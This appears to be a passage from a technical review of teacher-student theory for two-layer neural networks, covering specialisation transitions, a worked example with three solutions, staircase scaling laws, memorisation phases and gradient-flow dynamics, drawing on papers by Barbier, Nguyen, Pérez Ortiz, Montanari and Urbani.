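
If σ(u) = u² and all a_j are equal, the labels depend on the weight vectors only through S. Rotating the weight vectors among themselves leaves S unchanged, so no amount of data can identify any individual w_j.

### Specialisation

For general activations, the theory predicts two phases. With few samples per weight, the student learns the best quadratic approximation to the teacher, but all q_j are zero. At a critical value of n/d², some q_j become positive and individual student units align with individual teacher units, which physicists call specialisation. Units with large output weights specialise first, and units with equal output weights specialise together.

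This calculation is not a proof, because it uses the replica method and assumes that the outputs of the teacher and of posterior draws on a fresh input are jointly Gaussian. Wen and colleagues found that Gaussian equivalence can fail at n of order d² when the target depends on a single direction. Here the output is a sum over many units of comparable weight, so a central limit theorem is more plausible. Barbier and colleagues tested the assumption with ReLU units, d = 300, N = 150 and n = 3d², and found that the measured and predicted moment generating functions of the two outputs differed by 1.5% on average.

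They also compared the predicted error with that of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples from the posterior, at d = 150 and N = 75. Samplers that started near the teacher reached the Bayes-optimal error. With enough data, this error was lower than that of a random features model with about three times as many features as the network had parameters.

Starting near the teacher requires knowing its weights, so Barbier and colleagues also tried Adam, two Monte Carlo samplers, and a combination of message passing with a spectral method. For some teachers, especially those with discrete output weights, these algorithms stayed at solutions without specialisation even where specialisation was optimal. Other stationary points of the free entropy accurately predict the errors at which the algorithms got stuck, even for Adam. Barbier and colleagues estimate that specialising takes time exponential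 in d for many targets. Their evidence is numerical, so a faster algorithm could still exist.

### A signal-to-noise ratio for each unit

In *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, Nguyen and Barbier (2026) derive the same kind of equations without the replica method, for any n much larger than d and for very unequal output weights. They assume μ2 = 0 and orthonormal teacher vectors.

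The argument leaves out one hidden unit at a time. For unit j, the label consists of a_jσ(⟨w_j, x⟩), the label noise and the part of the other units' output that the student has not yet learned. This last part acts like additional Gaussian noise with variance close to ε. Learning unit j then means estimating the d entries of w_j from n observations with signal strength a_j² and noise variance τ² + ε, which explains the form of snr_j.

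Given its signal-to-noise ratio λ, a unit has the overlap m(λ) that maximises

λc(q) + q + log(1 − q).

When c starts at the third power of q, a small overlap gains less from the first term than it costs in the others. The maximum therefore stays at q = 0 until λ reaches the threshold

λ_c = min_q [−q − log(1 − q)]/c(q),

where it jumps to a positive value. Substituting q_j = m(snr_j) into the formula for ε leaves one equation in one unknown:

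ε = c(1) − Σ_j a_j²c(m((n/d)a_j²/(τ² + ε))).

Nguyen and Barbier solve it by bisection and check numerically that the solution is unique. For networks with two hidden layers, they alternate between a damped iteration for the second layer and a search over the overlap of the first.

### An example with three solutions

Nguyen and Barbier mention a case in which uniqueness fails, and this case can be solved by hand. Let σ = He_3, so that c(q) = q³, and let all a_j² equal 1/N, with τ² = 0.02 and n = 1.07Nd. All units have the same overlap q, and the error is 1 − q³.

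The threshold is λ_c ≈ 1.456. A positive overlap has to satisfy 3λq(1 − q) = 1, and inserting λ = 1.07/(1.02 − q³) gives

3.21q(1 − q) = 1.02 − q³.

This cubic has two roots between 0 and 1. The value q = 0 is also a solution, since its signal-to-noise ratio of 1.05 is below the threshold.

| q | ε | Signal-to-noise ratio | Ω/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.05 | −0.021 |
| 0.717 | 0.631 | 1.64 | −0.087 |
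| 0.884 | 0.310 | 3.25 | −0.081 |

Ω is largest at q = 0, so even the best estimator learns only the linear part here. Bisection over ε between 0 and 1 converges to 0.310, which is wrong, so a program should scan for all solutions and compare their values of Ω. Nguyen and Barbier call Ω an educated guess in their general setting because it does not follow from the leave-one-out argument, but it agrees with the replica result for n of order d².

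Repeating the comparison at other sample sizes puts the transition at n ≈ 1.113Nd, where q jumps from 0 to about 0.936 and the error falls from 1 to 0.18. With d = 200 and N = 100, this happens at about 22,250 samples. Nguyen and Barbier's explicit formula for the first transition, λ_c(τ² + c(1))Nd for equal output weights, gives 1.485Nd instead. At that sample size, q = 0 stops solving the equations, but this marks the transition only if the solution is unique.

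The point of zero overlap, q = 0, remains a local maximum of Ω for every finite n/(Nd). A procedure that starts there and increases Ω in small steps therefore stays there, however large this ratio is. This may explain why an algorithm with a random start can fail to reach specialisation even when it is possible in principle.

### A staircase and a scaling law

When the output weights differ, the units cross the threshold one after another. Each crossing makes one overlap jump and the error drop, so the learning curve looks like a staircase. Let N_c be the number of units above the threshold. A unit well above it contributes about (τ² + ε)d/n to the error, the usual price of estimating d numbers from n samples. A unit below it contributes its full variance, a_j²c(1). Hence, up to constants,

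ε ≈ N_c d/n + Σ_{j>N_c} a_j².

Suppose that a_j is proportional to j^(−β) with β > 1/2. The last learned unit satisfies (n/d)N_c^(−2β) ≈ 1, so N_c grows like (n/d)^(1/(2β)). Both terms in the error are then of order

(n/d)^(1/(2β) − 1).

Once n exceeds the order of N^(2β)d, the student has learned all units, and the error falls like Nd/n. For β = 1, quadrupling the number of samples before this point doubles the number of learned units and halves the error, while quadrupling it after this point divides the error by four.

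The derivation is heuristic, and Nguyen and Barbier prove only one of its assumptions, for equal output weights. Their Monte Carlo simulations with d = 200 and N = 100 agree with the predicted overlaps and errors. However, the simulations started with the first N_c units equal to the teacher's, so they do not test the prediction of N_c.

In a separate experiment, Nguyen and Barbier used an ordinary optimiser, Adam, to train students of various widths on a teacher with 100 tanh units, d = 200, β = 1 and noise variance 0.01. The errors of students with width close to N_c followed the predicted exponents but stayed somewhat above the optimum. Wider students did worse because units whose directions could not be learned from the available data fitted noise. At n = 2Nd, a student narrower than the teacher had a lower error than one of the teacher's full width. By contrast, extra width never increased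 the error of random features with the best ridge penalty.

In the second regime, the roughly 5% of units with the smallest output weights remained unlearned. Nguyen and Barbier cannot tell whether the cause is a higher threshold for efficient algorithms or their own training settings.

Adding a second hidden layer changes the first transition. Whatever the output weights, the student learns nothing until n is of order N_1d, where N_1 is the width of the first hidden layer. The first layer and the strongest units of the second then become learnable together, and beyond this point the error is of order N_1d/n. The derivation starts from an extension of the replica formula, and Monte Carlo simulations agree with the result.

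### Networks with few hidden units

The theory is simpler when the width N is large but much smaller than d, because the overlaps then form small matrices and no matrix-denoising term appears. In *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting*, Pérez Ortiz, Nwemadji and colleagues (2025) let d go to infinity first and then N, with n/(Nd) fixed. In their setting, the output weights are known and the student learns only the first layer. When all output weights are equal, Ω/N depends on n, N and d only through this same ratio.

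In the Bayes-optimal case, the two theories give the same error for activations with μ2 = 0. When μ2 ≠ 0, the errors agree at every sample size only as N/d → 0. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues plot an example with N/d = 1/50, which is already close to this limit. With more hidden units, the student can learn the quadratic part before specialising.

Pérez Ortiz and colleagues go beyond the Bayes-optimal student and also analyse minimisers of a training loss with weight decay. Their replica calculation finds three kinds of solution:

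- In the permutation-symmetric phase, every student unit is equally correlated with every teacher unit.
- In the memorisation phase, different solutions for the same data resemble one another, unit by unit, but their units do not align with the teacher's.
- In the specialised phase, each student unit aligns with one teacher unit.

Memorisation cannot occur in the Bayes-optimal problem, because two posterior draws cannot resemble each other more than they resemble the teacher. When both layers are trained, memorisation makes the best weight decay change abruptly as the number of samples grows. With too few samples for the hidden units to specialise, strong decay prevents memorisation and brings the error close to the Bayes-optimal error. Past the specialisation transition, the decay has to drop sharply so that the units can align with the teacher's, but it must stay strong enough to prevent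 memorisation.

For noiseless regression, the Bayes-optimal error reaches zero at n = Nd, when there are as many equations as unknown weights. With N = 10 and d = 500, gradient descent from a random start found the specialised solution only at about n = 2.3Nd for ReLU and 2.5Nd for erf. With fewer samples, its error matched the theory for typical minimisers of the loss, which lie in the memorisation phase. Some simulations that started near the teacher had errors below the Bayes-optimal limit, which is impossible for a properly sampled posterior in a large network. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues attribute these low errors to the starting point and incomplete sampling.

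The replica results for general losses have no proof. For the Bayes-optimal error, Benjamin Aubin and co-authors supported the replica formula in 2018 with theorems for smooth bounded activations.

### Overlaps at two times

The posterior and the minimisers of a loss say nothing about the order in which a network learns. In *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, Andrea Montanari and Pierfrancesco Urbani follow gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps. The network is

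f(x) = (1/N) Σ_j a_jσ(⟨w_j, x⟩),

where each w_j keeps length 1 and both layers train on the same n samples throughout. Here n and d go to infinity first and N afterwards, with n/(Nd) fixed.

To account for this reuse of samples, dynamical mean-field theory works with two functions of two times:

C_ij(t, s) = ⟨w_i(t), w_j(s)⟩

and R_ij(t, s), the response of w_i at time t to a small push on w_j at time s. The response has the role that γ had for logistic regression. If all a_j start equal and the w_j start at random, only two versions of each function remain, one for i = j and one for i ≠ j.

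The equations for C and R contain integrals over the past. They involve no later times, so one can solve them by moving forward in small time steps, summing over all earlier steps each time. The test error needs only the values at equal times. Suppose the target is σ(⟨e, x⟩) for a unit vector e, let q(t) be each unit's overlap with e, and let C(t, t) be the overlap of two different units. The error against the noiseless target is

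R = c(1) − 2a·c(q) + a²[c(1)/N + (1 − 1/N)c(C(t, t))],

where c again includes the linear term. This is F² − 2M + Q, with F² the variance of the target and overlaps that now depend on time.

### Learning first, overfitting later

When the a_j start at a size that does not depend on N, wide networks go through three stages. The table describes these stages for noisy labels and n = 0.3Nd.

| Training time | Output weights a_j | Overlap with e | Errors |
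|---|---|---|---|
| of order 1 | of order 1 | rises | training and test error fall together |
| between 1 and N | grow, but stay well below √N | mostly kept | training error falls slowly, test error changes little |
| of order N or more | reach order √N | falls to order 1/√N | training error goes to zero, test error rises |

In the first stage, the memory of past steps has no effect, and the theory reduces to two ordinary differential equations:

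dq/dt = (n/(Nd))·a(1 − q²)[c′(q) − a·q·c′(q²)],

da/dt = (n/(Nd))·[c(q) − a·c(q²)].

If μ1 ≠ 0 and a starts positive, they lead to a = q = 1, where the network equals the target.

The network cannot overfit early in training because fitting noise requires large output weights. Peter Bartlett proved that the correlation between the network's outputs and pure noise is at most a constant times a√(d/n). With n proportional to Nd, a must therefore reach order √N before the network can fit the noise. While a grows slowly, the other quantities adjust quickly and take nearly the values they would have if a were fixed. Numerical solutions support this description, but it is not known whether it is exact as N → ∞.

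In the last stage, the units lose their alignment with e, and the test error approaches that of a kernel method with a fixed kernel. Montanari and Urbani call this feature unlearning. Stopping training at the end of the first stage avoids it, and at fixed n/(Nd) a larger network allows more time to stop. If the a_j start at order √N instead, the network learns only the best linear approximation to the target and then begins to fit noise, much as a random features model would.

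These results describe what a training algorithm reaches, not the best possible estimator. Most of them come from a non-rigorous calculation for the Gaussian process that replaces the network's output. In simulations with d = 200, real networks trained by stochastic gradient descent follow the predicted curves closely. For the original network with bounded, sufficiently smooth activations, Montanari and Urbani prove that the gap between test and training error is at most of order (1 + t)²/√N, so overfitting cannot begin before a time of order N^(1/4). They also prove that the two differential equations hold up to times of order (log N)^(1/3). The evidence that overfitting begins at times of order N comes from the Gaussian calculation and the simulations.
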